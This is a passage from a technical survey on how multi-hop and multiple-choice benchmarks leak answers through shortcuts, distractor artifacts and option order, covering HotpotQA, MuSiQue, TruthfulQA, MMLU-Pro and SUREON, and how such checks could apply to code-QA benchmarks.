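| Chosen to fool the model | 46.8 | 60.1 |
| Chosen, with matching types | 40.7 | 58.4 |

The retrained model scored 60 on the new passages while still reading one paragraph at a time. Most of the fall from 67 to 47 therefore came from weaknesses of one trained model that retraining could remove, rather than from a need for the second paragraph. The retrained model did about as well on the original passages, so it probably hadn't just learned to recognise the new ones. The new passages still made some lasting difference, since the score never returned to 67.

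The filters for the Ukrainian law questions and LongCodeQA also failed against a second model, but that model was newer in both cases. Min and colleagues' result is more worrying because their second model was no more powerful than the first. A distractor that fools a model is good evidence about that model, but to learn whether the question needs a second document, the writer has to give a model with only one document a fair chance to adapt.

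Adding more passages didn't solve the problem either. The single-paragraph model still scored 53.1 when it had to choose among 500 search results plus the needed paragraphs.

### A false document with a broken link

In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) wrote new distractor passages instead of searching for existing ones. They sampled 50 bridge questions and found that 26 could be answered by a shortcut that used only the last step. For those questions, a good distractor passage would lead a reader who takes the shortcut to a wrong answer, while a reader who follows the whole chain would still reach the correct one.

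One example concerns Sachin Warrier, a singer who once worked as a software engineer at Tata Consultancy Services. The question asks where the company he worked for has its headquarters. One paragraph names the company, and another gives its headquarters as Mumbai. No distractor passage mentions a headquarters, so a model can find the answer by searching for that word and ignoring Warrier.

Jiang and Bansal's program, AddDoc, begins by copying the paragraph about Tata Consultancy Services and changing Mumbai to Delhi in the copy. It picks the replacement from the ten words closest to the original in a standard set of word vectors. At this point the passages contradict each other, because the company's headquarters are in Mumbai in one paragraph and in Delhi in the other.

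The program therefore also replaces the bridge entity, which links the two needed paragraphs. It picks a title at random from elsewhere in the dataset, in this case Valencia Street Circuit. The false paragraph now describes an Indian technology company called Valencia Street Circuit Limited, with headquarters in Delhi. Warrier never worked there, so the answer is still Mumbai. A model that only looks for a headquarters finds two cities and has no basis for choosing between them.

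The random title creates a new clue. No other paragraph mentions it, so a model could learn to ignore any paragraph with an isolated title. To prevent this, Jiang and Bansal add a real paragraph that contains the same title. Each added paragraph replaces an irrelevant one, so the total stays the same. They saw no sign that their models used the clue, but wanted to prevent later models from using it.

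The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the correct one exactly. Some models also learned to mark the sentences that support the answer.

| Model | Original passages | False documents | False documents, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hop | 42.3 | 26.7 | 37.7 |
| One-hop, marks evidence | 43.1 | 34.0 | 44.7 |
| Two-hop | 47.7 | 34.7 | 40.7 |
| Two-hop, marks evidence | 46.4 | 32.3 | 46.9 |

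When the false documents made the basic one-hop model change a correct answer to a wrong one, the new answer included text from a false document 96% of the time. Jiang and Bansal checked 50 of the altered examples and found nothing that contradicted the correct answer. The drop in scores is therefore good evidence that the models had been using the shortcut.

The recovery after retraining is harder to interpret because the models may have learned either to follow the chain or to spot false documents. AddDoc leaves plenty of clues that a document is false. Valencia Street Circuit is a motor-racing track, and the false paragraph puts Delhi in Maharashtra, the state where Mumbai is. A model that has learned basic facts about these places can reject the paragraph without reading about Warrier.

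AddDoc also can't fix a question whose answer needs only one paragraph. One question asks who produced Jennifer Kent's first film as a director. A single paragraph says that *The Babadook* was her first film and names its producers, so any false paragraph would have to contradict that paragraph.

The method carries over well to code. In the timeout example, a writer could add old_client.py, a copy of client.py that triples the timeout instead of doubling it. The third attempt would wait 45 seconds, so 45 becomes a wrong option. A model that searches for fetch by name, without checking which file job.py imports it from, could choose 45. Some other file should import old_client.py, for the same reason that Jiang and Bansal balanced their titles. Real repositories often contain old copies like this. Running job.py would confirm that the correct answer is still 20.

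### Disconnected reasoning

A single-paragraph model shows that some system can answer without connecting the paragraphs, but not how much of another model's score comes from answering this way. In *Is Multihop QA in DIRE Condition?*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2020) tried to measure that share for any model.

"Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?" defines disconnected reasoning as combining results from separate parts of the input, none of which contains all the needed facts. In its example, the question is which country became independent when the cold war started. A model should find the year, 1947, and use it to pick out India. But if India is the only country in the passages with a date of independence, a model can choose India without using the year. It can find the fact about the cold war separately, and so list both supporting facts correctly without connecting them.

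The probe splits the needed facts into two groups. The model answers the question twice, with a different group missing each time and all the irrelevant passages left in place. The probe keeps the answer the model is more confident in. If that answer is correct, the model could have reached it without connecting the two groups.

With two facts there is only one way to split them. With n facts, each can go into either group, which gives 2ⁿ arrangements. Two of these leave a group empty, and the rest come in pairs that differ only in which group comes first. The number of splits is therefore

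(2ⁿ − 2)/2 = 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1.

Three facts give three splits, and six facts give 31. The probe must test every split because a model may connect two facts without using the third, and only the split that separates the third fact from the other two will reveal this. Success on one split is enough to count the question as answerable by disconnected reasoning.

When assessing a particular model, Trivedi and colleagues count a question against it only to the extent that the model also answers the question correctly with the full input. XLNet, a leading model of the time, scored 71.9 F1 on HotpotQA, and all but 17.5 points of that could have come from disconnected reasoning. A much simpler and older network had nearly as many points that disconnected reasoning could not account for, so most of the apparent progress between the two may have come from getting better at taking shortcuts. To check the probe,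 Trivedi and colleagues ran it on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time. As expected, this version scored almost the same on the probe as on HotpotQA.

The probe shows only that a model could have answered without connecting the facts. The model may still connect them when it sees them all. Trivedi and colleagues also concede that the probe is unfair to a model that has already memorized a missing fact. This is a much bigger problem with today's models, which may have memorized both the year and the country.

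### The probe on a three-file question

HotpotQA's answers are words from the text, so a blind guess is rarely right. With four options, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time, and a model gets several chances in the probe. The following application to the timeout question is a constructed example and does not come from Trivedi and colleagues.

| Split | First group alone | Second group alone |
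|---|---|---|
| config.py / client.py and job.py | 30 | 20 |
| client.py / config.py and job.py | a guess | 5 |
| job.py / config.py and client.py | 5 | 120 |

The correct answer is 20. A model that reads carefully will reach it in the first split and will probably be more confident in it than in 30. The probe then correctly flags the question, because answering it doesn't require config.py. This result depends on having the right list of needed files. If the writer lists only client.py and job.py, there is a single split, and the model sees config.py throughout. It answers 120 without job.py and 5 without client.py, so the probe doesn't flag the question.

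Now take a model that ignores the code and guesses. Whichever of its two guesses the probe keeps, it has a 25% chance of being correct. If the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one of the three splits succeeds is

1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%.

Chance alone would produce a raw result of 58% on three-file questions, so that result is no evidence of disconnected reasoning. With six files and 31 splits, chance would produce 99.99%. The usual correction for chance turns a raw result of 70% on three-file questions into (0.70 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 29%.

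The problem remains even when counting only the questions that the model also gets right with all the files. The guesser gets 25% of those right, and the probe attributes 58% of those correct answers, or 14.5 points, to disconnected reasoning. The other 10.5 points look like real reasoning across files, even though the guesser read nothing. Shuffled runs and a threshold, as in Ovcharov's filter, would be safer.

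The number of runs would be manageable. Each SWE-QA question has one split if it uses two chunks and three splits if it uses three. One pass over all 9,072 questions would take about 36,000 runs per model, four times as many as the main experiment.

### Adding questions that have no answer

Trivedi and colleagues also found a way to make an existing dataset harder to answer by disconnected reasoning. They add versions of each question in which the text lacks some of the needed facts, and the model has to say whether each version's text is sufficient. A question with two needed facts has one sufficient version and two insufficient ones. The model gets its usual score for answering the sufficient version only if it judges all three correctly, and otherwise gets no credit.

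A model that doesn't connect facts tends not to detect when one is missing. Without the fact about the Cold War, it may pair another war that began in 1950 with India's independence in 1947, despite the mismatch. Trivedi and colleagues also remove one irrelevant passage from the sufficient version, so that a model can't identify that version by its length.

XLNet, trained directly on the probe to test how far disconnected reasoning could go, reached 59.8 F1 on HotpotQA and 40.7 on the version with insufficient copies. On a stricter measure that also includes finding the supporting sentences, the score was 47 with Jiang and Bansal's false documents, 36 with the insufficient copies, and 33 with both. Reviewers checked 115 of the irrelevant paragraphs and found only two that could have supplied a missing fact, so few of the "insufficient" labels are likely to be wrong.

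A multiple-choice question about code could do the same with a fifth option, "these files do not determine the answer". Three needed files would give seven versions, one complete and six incomplete. Giving credit only when all seven answers are right limits lucky guesses. A model guessing independently on each version would succeed at most 1.4% of the time, and only if it picked the fifth option six times out of seven on average. But the list of needed files again has to be right. If the original timeout question counted config.py as needed, a model that correctly answered 20 without it would lose all credit.

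Another complication with code is that imports reveal missing files. If client.py imports a value from config.py but config.py is absent, a model can detect that something is missing without understanding what the value does. The complete version should therefore also lack a file that the code imports but the question doesn't need.

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) examines clues in text that can reveal whether a set of passages is sufficient to answer a question. Deleting a needed passage changes the number of passages. Replacing it keeps the number constant, but the replacement may share fewer words with the question. In NeoQA, where the sets range from one passage to 120, the number of passages alone was a weak predictor of sufficiency, with a score of 0.563.

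### MuSiQue: testing the links first

People wrote HotpotQA's questions to require two steps, but researchers later found that many needed only one. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) started with single-step questions and joined them only after testing the link between them. It has about 25,000 questions, each with two to four steps.

"Who was the first president of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) can be joined into "Who succeeded the first president of Namibia?" Before joining a pair, Trivedi and colleagues hid the name in the second question, leaving "Who succeeded [blank]?", and gave it to trained models with the needed paragraph and nine others. If the models could still find the answer, the second question didn't depend on the first, so they dropped the pair. They also dropped pairs if the models could answer the first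 question without any text. About three quarters of the first questions passed, but only 26.5% of the second ones did.

They explain the aim with a simple model. Suppose a system completes each step correctly with probability p, so it completes a chain of k steps with probability pᵏ. Suppose it can also do the last step without the earlier ones with probability r, however long the chain is. A good dataset keeps r below pᵏ. With p = 0.8 and four steps, for example, r has to be below about 0.41.

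Under the same model, a score that doesn't fall as chains get longer may be a warning sign. On MuSiQue questions with two, three and four hops, a system that worked step by step scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 F1, while one that answered directly stayed at about 42. LongCodeQA's flat scores across repository sizes are a rougher sign of the same kind.

MuSiQue supplies 20 paragraphs with each question, and most of the distractors are paragraphs that could be needed for other questions. When Trivedi and colleagues drew the distractors from all of Wikipedia instead, a model that never saw the question could pick out the needed paragraphs with an F1 of 66.4, compared with zero when the distractors were reused paragraphs. A code benchmark could likewise use files that other questions depend on as distractors, instead of choosing them at random, as RepoReasoner does.

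| F1 | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84.5 | 78.0 |
| Model with one paragraph | 64.8 | 32.0 |
| Model with the question only | 19.6 | 4.6 |
| Model trained on the disconnected-reasoning probe | 68.8 | 37.8 |

Choosing the questions affected the one-paragraph model's score more than choosing the passages did. Removing the test of the links raised the score from 32.0 to 59.2, while drawing distractor passages from all of Wikipedia raised it to 41.7. The first comparison is a little rough, because a program rather than people joined the untested questions.

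The filter was incomplete. When Trivedi and colleagues trained new models on the finished dataset and repeated the test, 21% of the second questions failed. A much stricter version of MuSiQue pairs every question with a copy that lacks the information needed to answer it. On that version's test set, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3. One of the researchers judged 50 examples by hand and agreed with the label on 45, so a strong model would also lose some points to bad labels.

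Newer datasets still use people to look for the same fault. Annotators for *Omanic* (2026) try to answer the questions without completing the intermediate steps. This check is sensible, but people can miss shortcuts that models find, as happened with the replacement for LongCodeQA.

### The old tests on language models

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, repeated several of these tests on language models that had not been trained specifically on HotpotQA. Llama-2-13B scored 68.7 F1 on one set of questions and 44.2 on a similar set with the linking paragraph removed. It could therefore often answer without that paragraph, either because it had learned the missing facts in training or because the questions didn't require them.

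Jiang and Bansal's false documents, by contrast, no longer lowered scores. Llama-2-13B scored 50.3 without them and 51.7 with them, and the scores of two larger models hardly changed. Bhuiya and colleagues conclude that language models use subtler shortcuts than matching words. The odd facts that AddDoc leaves behind may also have helped the models recognize the false documents.

They therefore had GPT-4 write pairs of paragraphs that together form a complete false chain. One question was how many people fit in the arena where the Lewiston Maineiacs, an ice hockey team, played their home games. They changed "home" to "playoff", and GPT-4 wrote one paragraph that placed the playoff games in Maple Leaf Arena and another that gave this arena 4,500 seats. With such paragraphs present, GPT-3.5's score fell from 77.2 to 52.7 and Llama-2-70B's from 67.7 to 53.2. GPT-4's score fell 14 points with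 four such paragraphs.

The hockey example is not entirely fair, because a playoff game can also be a home game. But Bhuiya and colleagues checked all 132 examples in which they had changed something other than a name, and discarded 13 with contradictions. The complete chain also seems to matter less than they suggest. Llama-2-70B lost 15.6 points when the false paragraphs connected, and still lost 12.8 when they came from different chains and didn't connect. GPT-3.5 lost slightly more with the unconnected paragraphs.

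*CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) takes the idea closer to what cross-file questions need. It starts from MuSiQue and uses a language model to replace the facts in each chain with invented ones, so that the model being tested can't answer from memory. For a three-hop question, the language model then writes three false chains, one leaving the correct chain at each hop.

Without the text, both tested models got no exact matches. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 59.1% with MuSiQue's original paragraphs and 50.9% with the invented facts. Adding the false chains lowered this to 47.7% in one table, but the main results give 44.3% for the same condition, so the drop was either 3.2 or 6.6 points. If it was 3.2, most of the difficulty came from the invented facts, and some of it could be due to errors in the rewriting.

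Yun and colleagues record only whether an answer is right. Because each false chain ends in a different wrong answer, they could also record which chain a model followed and learn where it went wrong. A multiple-choice version could use these wrong answers as options, so that a question about three files had one wrong option for each place where a model might go wrong. *CRiT-QA* warns that text written by a language model may have a recognisable style, which a model could use to tell the false passages from the true ones.

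Distractor passages may be becoming less effective anyway. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that models with extended reasoning do as well in long, noisy inputs as when they see only the needed passages. Developers have also begun to train models on distractors. The training data in *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) includes 6,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and a similar dataset, some with passages that follow part of the correct chain and then lead to a wrong conclusion. In 2019, models recovered much of their score after training on misleading passages, and the same could happen here.

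Questions with more hops remain harder. In *Track, Rank, Crack* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a standard method for using tools scored 70.2, 65.6 and 50.3 F1 on MuSiQue questions with two, three and four hops. Scores would be expected to fall this way if the model follows the steps, although the longer questions may also be lower in quality. On HotpotQA it scored 76.9, only ten points above the single-paragraph model of 2019. The older model had been trained on HotpotQA's style of answer, which helps because F1 is based on matching words.

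The closest recent control for code, *Code-QA-Bench* (2026), removes documentation instead of files. It strips the manuals and the explanatory text inside functions from ten of the SWE-bench repositories, so models have to work from the code itself. This would have helped with SWE-QA's question about Scaled. But a model may remember the documentation of a popular project, and a question that needs code may still need only one file. Testing whether a question needs more than one file requires hiding the files one group at a time.

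## Finding the key without the question: TruthfulQA, HellaSwag, MMLU-Pro and SUREON

The choices-only test hides the question as well as the files. Researchers have used it mainly on tests of general knowledge, but distractors about code can give away the answer in the same way.

### How options give away the key

Length is the simplest clue. Chandak and colleagues give an example from MMLU-Pro, a collection of hard exam questions with up to ten options each. The question asks which components of eukaryotic cells are missing from bacteria. Nine options list three components, and the correct one lists six. Correct answers that are shorter than the wrong ones help a guesser just as much. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HaluEval, a dataset that contrasts accurate answers with invented ones, the accurate answers average 2.3 words and the invented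 ones 11.2.

Another MMLU-Pro question asks for the total change in entropy when half a mole of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible expansion at constant temperature. The key, 0, is the only option without a unit. The gas gains about 2.9 joules per kelvin and its surroundings lose the same amount, so someone who forgets the surroundings will answer 2.9. The most important distractor is therefore 2.9, but it is not among the nine given. Gemma-3-27B left out the surroundings and chose 3.2, the closest option. A more careful model would rework the problem on finding no 2.9 among the options.

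Options can also differ because they have different authors. In HellaSwag, a test of common sense, a model chooses the most plausible ending for a short text. People wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave Llama-2-70B only the endings, with ten solved examples, and it chose correctly 58.5% of the time. They suspect the human endings are recognisable by their style, and advise benchmark writers to produce all the options in the same way.

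### The odd one out

TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was designed for written answers. To help with grading, each question has several correct and incorrect reference answers, many of which paraphrase one another. TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version that puts one correct answer beside four or five incorrect ones. One question asks what happens if you stare at your reflection in a lake. The key is that nothing happens. In two of the five wrong options you fall into the lake, and in the other three you drown, die or fall in love with yourself.

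*Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) exploits this weakness with two rules. The first discards any option that implies another. For example, if one option is that a song is about smoking weed and another is that it is about smoking marijuana, neither can be the only correct answer. The second rule picks the option that is unlike the rest. A simple decision tree that combines the two rules could in theory score 79.6% without access to the question. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the rules, it answered about two thirds of the questions correctly, compared with 22% for random guessing.

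The attack works only if all the options appear in the same prompt. TruthfulQA's original scoring method calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer separately. The shortcut appeared when people began listing the options together, so changing how a test is run can create a leak even if the questions stay the same.

Targeted distractors can make the key stand out in the same way. Suppose the options in the timeout question were 20, 30, 60 and 120. A model that misses the override gets 30, 60 or 120, depending on whether it doubles the timeout zero, one or two times. Each distractor matches a real mistake, but the key, 20, is the only option that doesn't fit the doubling series.

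Evans, Chua and Lin (2025) responded with a two-option version in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*. Each question has one correct answer and one incorrect answer that expresses the misconception, so neither can be the odd one out. The two answers are similar in length and format where possible.

They also argue that models hadn't been using the odd-one-out rule much. If the extra options had helped models narrow down the answer, capable models should have done better on the original version, but nearly all did better with two options. This is weak evidence, because guessing is easier with two options. Suppose a model knows 60% of the answers. With two options, it guesses half of the rest correctly and scores 80%. With five, it would score 68% by guessing at random. If the odd-one-out rule raised its success on the answers it doesn't know from 20% to 45%, it would score 78%, which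 is still lower than its score with two options even though it relies heavily on the rule.

The new version removed one leak but kept others. Namjoo and colleagues measured six surface features of each answer, including length, hedging and negation, and trained a simple classifier to label answers as true or false without the questions. It was right 68.9% of the time. Negation mattered most, and accuracy fell to 62.5% without the negation count. According to the project page for *Judging by the Cover*, 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. "No" is often the right response to a question about a misconception, so this difference isn't simply carelessness.

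### A model trained on options alone

Chandak and colleagues ran the hardest form of the choices-only test. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the key from the options without seeing the question, then tested it on items it hadn't trained on. The table shows its accuracy in per cent, with the usual correction for guessing in the last column.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy | Corrected |
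|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, two-option version | 2 | 50 | 83 | 66 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 25 | 87 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag | 4 | 25 | 93 | 91 |
| MMLU | 4 | 25 | 39 | 19 |
| YourBench's imitation of MMLU | 4 | 25 | 61 | 48 |
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 41 | 34 |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10 | 34 | 27 |
| MMMU-Pro | 10 | 10 | 51 | 46 |

(The row for YourBench assumes four options, as in MMLU. The HellaSwag figure may come from DeBERTa, a smaller network that Chandak and colleagues also trained.)

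For a test with two options, there is an exact relation between the best possible score and how different the correct and incorrect answers are. Let x be an ordered pair of options. P(x) is the probability of seeing that pair when the key comes first, and Q(x) is the probability when the key comes second. If both orders are equally common, the best guesser picks whichever is more probable, and its accuracy is

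½ Σ max(P(x), Q(x)) = (1 + TV)/2, where TV = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|.

TV is the total variation distance, which Chandak and colleagues name as the theoretical measure of separability. It is 0 when the options carry no information about the key and 1 when they always identify it. If the two answers in a pair are treated as independent, the distance for the opening negation alone is 0.25 − 0.06 = 0.19, so a guesser using only that clue could score at most 59.5%. The trained model's 83% implies a distance of at least 0.66. The true distance could be larger because a better guesser may exist, but with a few hundred test questions, chance could also have shifted the 83% by about four points either way.

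Some of that separability comes from knowledge rather than style. Many TruthfulQA options are complete statements, such as "No, water cannot be turned into wine", and a model can judge whether they are true without seeing the question. The six surface features contain no information about the world, so the 68.9% is better evidence that the writing style gives away the answer. The same problem would affect a code benchmark whose options are full sentences about a well-known project. A model that remembers the project could pick the only true sentence without knowing the question.

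### Why ten options can leak more than four

MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects, with four options each. MMLU-Pro was meant to be harder, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra distractors to bring the number of options to ten. This lowers the expected score from random guessing from 25% to 10%. But the trained model scored slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU. After correction for guessing, it scored 19% on MMLU and 34% on MMLU-Pro.

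Different authorship could explain nearly all of this. If the trained model can recognise the six distractors that GPT-4 Turbo added, four options remain, and guessing among them gives 25%. If it can also use the clues that gave it 39% on MMLU, it would score 39% here too. It scored 41%. The match is only suggestive, because the two benchmarks don't contain the same questions. But an extra option makes guessing harder only if a model can't easily tell it from the rest.

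The options can still leak the key when a single author writes all of them. YourBench is a tool that has a language model write whole tests from documents, including the questions, keys and distractors, and its imitation of MMLU leaked far more than the original. Writing a true statement and inventing false ones are different tasks, and a model's wording can differ between them. Elkoussy and Perez also used one model for all the options in SWE-QA, and their final restyling of the key doesn't rule out such a leak.

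### Prompting understates the leak

Given only the answer options, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro without training and 41% after training. Prompting alone would have missed more than half of the leak, measured as accuracy above chance.

One reason is that a prompted model has to guess which way a pattern runs, and it will sometimes get it backwards. True answers tend to be slightly longer than false ones in TruthfulQA but much shorter in HaluEval. The key can be the option least like the others, as in TruthfulQA, or the one most like them, as the SWE-QA prompts might produce. A few hundred solved examples are enough to determine the direction.

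GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag that other researchers selected to reduce several faults. When prompted models see only the options, they do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. After training, however, a model scored 93% on GoldenSwag, higher than on HellaSwag. The selection evidently left patterns that training can find but prompting can miss.

Training on a benchmark's options with the question removed is a relevant test, even though few models are trained that way. Developers train models on large collections of multiple-choice questions, often from the same sources as the benchmark or written by the same models, and those collections can teach the same patterns.

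### Shortcuts that models may not take

Chandak and colleagues accept that a model may not use such shortcuts when it can see the question, as Balepur and Rudinger's contrast set suggested. A model can also do well on a choices-only test by using something closer to reasoning.

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur and colleagues tested several possible explanations separately. To check for memorisation, they showed four models each question with the correct answer printed next to all four letters, with four blank options, or with no options. Only a model that had memorised the correct letter could do well, and none did much better than always giving the most common letter. They then had models judge each option on its own. On two of the three datasets, the models did worse this way than when they saw the options together, so they were probably comparing them.

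Finally, they asked the models to guess the missing question and answer it. Among 43 cases where Llama-2 guessed an answerable question and chose the key, the guessed question had the same meaning as the original 42% of the time. Llama-2 can therefore sometimes reconstruct the question, but in more than half of these cases it chose the key without doing so.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, repeated the test with newer models that can write out their reasoning before answering. They ran 12 models on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. All the models did well above chance from the options alone, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Reasoning significantly improved scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw both the question and the options, but in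 only 15 when they saw just the options. On ARC without the questions, reasoning raised GPT-5 Mini's score from 46.4% to 52.9% and lowered Command R's from 45.3% to 44.4%. Longer reasoning made little difference.

The researchers then classified the strategies in 180 of these reasoning texts. Some were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to infer the missing question. On ARC, the question a model guessed matched the original 83% of the time when it chose the key and 9% of the time when it chose a wrong option. Models also used shallow clues more often when they failed on ARC, but no strategy predicted success or failure on MMLU.

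This is reasonable evidence that choices-only success isn't all trickery, though a model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. The models may also have seen these old public questions in training, which would make them easier to reconstruct. *BenchMarker* found that models given the full input scored much higher on questions they could also solve from the options alone, but slightly lower on questions flagged as having a shortcut. Some questions that models can answer from the options alone may therefore just be easy.

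One example from the 2025 work also suggests an easy repair. The question asks what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options are a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, seeing only the options, chose the car engine because the others belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also correct, Gemini chose the glass bottle. This took a single edit, but the writer had to know which clue the model was using. The new options also have an odd one out, though it is now a distractor.

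### The order of the options

Models can also favour a letter or position regardless of the option's content. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example with Phi-3-mini, a small model. Asked what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical in that order, the model correctly answers A. When the options are rotated so that heat is B, C or D, it still answers A and is wrong each time.

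In the three rotated orders, the model gives heat probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, and gives all the rest to whichever option is in position A. Each wrong option gets a large share only once, so heat wins comfortably if we average the probabilities over all four orders. A majority vote wouldn't help, because each option wins exactly once. The model did recognise the answer, but its preference for position A was slightly stronger.

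How much order matters depends on the model. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found accuracy gaps of roughly 13% to 75% when they reordered options. They suggested that models are most sensitive to order when they are uncertain between their top two or three choices. More recently, Tamba tried every order on four commercial models and could detect a position effect only when base accuracy was between about 60% and 95%. Above that range, models make too few mistakes for order to have much effect.

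*GYROval* (2026) notes that rotating k options takes k runs, whereas trying every order takes k factorial. With four options that means 4 runs or 24, and with ten it means 10 or more than 3.6 million. Rotation puts every option in every position once, which is enough to cancel a simple preference for one letter.

Changing the key's position does not remove clues in the content. If the key is the only option with six items in its list, it is still the only one wherever it appears. Ovcharov took 400 of the Ukrainian law questions and placed the key in each of the four positions in turn, again without showing the question. The average scores of the three models he tested stayed within 2.2 percentage points of their scores in the original order.

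### Removing the worst questions

Namjoo and colleagues repaired the two-option TruthfulQA by deleting questions. Their program fits the six-feature classifier, removes the pair of answers that most strongly follows the overall pattern, and refits the classifier. It stops when the classifier performs close to chance, then restores any pair that doesn't push its performance above the limit.

The program kept 476 of the 790 questions, and the classifier's accuracy fell from 68.9% to 52.2%. The ranking of 14 models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.915 between the old and new orders. Nobody has to write or check new text, but the method discards 40% of the questions. It also balances only the features that someone thought to measure. A language model trained on the options may find other features, and when the options are complete statements, it can still judge which one is true.

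### SUREON's repair, step by step

Perez, Rau and colleagues (2026), in *SUREON*, rewrote the distractors instead. SUREON's questions are about videos of surgery, and GPT-5 wrote them from transcripts of surgeons explaining what they are doing. The correct answers came from the surgeons' explanations and the distractors from the model's general knowledge, so the correct answers were longer and more specific.

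For each question, a search program collected up to 100 correct answers to similar questions as examples of style. Three language models then each wrote six distractors in that style. The final set was drawn at random from these 18, but couldn't all come from the same model. The new distractors closely match the correct answers in length.

The team gave Qwen3-VL-8B the questions and options from each set without the video. In this no-context test, both medical knowledge and clues in the wording can raise the score. They tested the model as released and again after training it on questions and options alone. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

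| Distractors | Three, untrained | Three, trained | Six, untrained | Six, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.0 | 25.0 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Original | 57.7 | 81.8 | – | – |
| Llama, no style examples | 48.1 | 88.2 | 38.9 | 86.7 |
| Llama, with style examples | 40.8 | 90.4 | 29.5 | 88.8 |
| Three models mixed, with examples | 40.1 | 78.9 | 27.7 | 72.5 |
| Correct answers to other questions | 55.6 | 69.9 | 46.3 | 62.3 |

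The rewriting worked well on the untrained model, whose score without the video fell from 57.7% to 40.1% with three distractors. With six, it scored 27.7%, but there is no original six-distractor score for comparison. The trained model's score fell by only three points. After correction for guessing, the trained model scored 72% with three distractors and 68% with six, so adding distractors helped less than the uncorrected scores suggest.

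The results for Llama are more worrying because examples of style made its distractors harder for the untrained model to reject but easier for the trained one. Matching length and vocabulary seems to remove the clues an untrained model would use, while leaving some regularity in Llama's writing that a model can learn through training. A team that checked its distractors only by prompting would have concluded that the examples helped.

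The wrong options in the last row are correct answers to other questions of the same type, so every option has the same kind of author. The trained model did worst on this set, which suggests that much of its success elsewhere came from telling real answers from invented ones. The untrained model did much better on it than on the mixed set, probably because many borrowed answers have nothing to do with the question. The SUREON team preferred the mixture as more consistent, and it does have the lower average, but the borrowed answers give a trained model fewer clues to the correct option.

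A code benchmark could try to get both advantages by using correct answers to other questions about the same files as wrong options. But one of these answers may also be correct for the new question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) draws options from a pool shared by a group of questions and has a model check whether any option besides the key also fully answers the question. The check takes one more model call per question and is only as reliable as the model's understanding of the material.

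### Filtering and hardening

Since rewriting hadn't fixed the leak, SUREON filtered the questions. Several versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, some trained without video, attempted each question five times. SUREON discarded any question that at least one version answered correctly three or more times. A version guessing at random would wrongly remove only about 2% of the good questions. The filter removed 62% of the 161,667 training questions it was applied to.

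The questions reserved for testing then went through a step called hardening. The team trained a stronger guesser and, for each question, drew up to 32 sets of distractors from the pool, stopping at the first set for which the guesser couldn't reliably pick the right answer. This makes efficient use of existing distractors, but 32 attempts leave a lot of room for luck. If only one set in ten makes the guesser fail, the search will still succeed 97% of the time. The chosen set may contain better distractors, or it may only exploit weaknesses specific to that guesser.

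The team checked whether the benchmark was specialised against Qwen by testing Gemma-4-31B, which had played no part in the filtering. Hardening lowered the blind score of a Qwen model trained on SUREON from 36.5% to 21.4%, but Gemma's only from 23.2% to 22.9%. The team takes Gemma's low score as evidence that the benchmark isn't specialised against Qwen. But that score was almost as low before hardening, so hardening had almost no benefit for Gemma. A fairer test would be to train a new guesser on hardened questions, because retraining removed much of the effect of misleading passages in HotpotQA.

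Surgeons then reviewed 602 questions and approved 340. Of the 178 rejections with a stated reason, 22.5% involved an ambiguous question or more than one correct answer, which is a risk when a program searches for tempting distractors. The review took about 32 hours, and the earlier distractor writing took 6.4 days of computing. On 74 questions that two surgeons reviewed independently, they agreed on only 70% of the approval decisions.

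On the final benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 31.8% without the video and 52.2% with it, and GPT-5.1 scored 25.8% and 46.8%. The video helped both models, but even without it they scored well above the 14.6% expected by chance. As with LongCodeQA, the filters relied on a weaker model, here one with eight billion parameters. Surgeons scored 64.9% overall but only 35.1% on questions about the reason for an action, so some of the approved questions may still be ambiguous.

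### The same options with different keys

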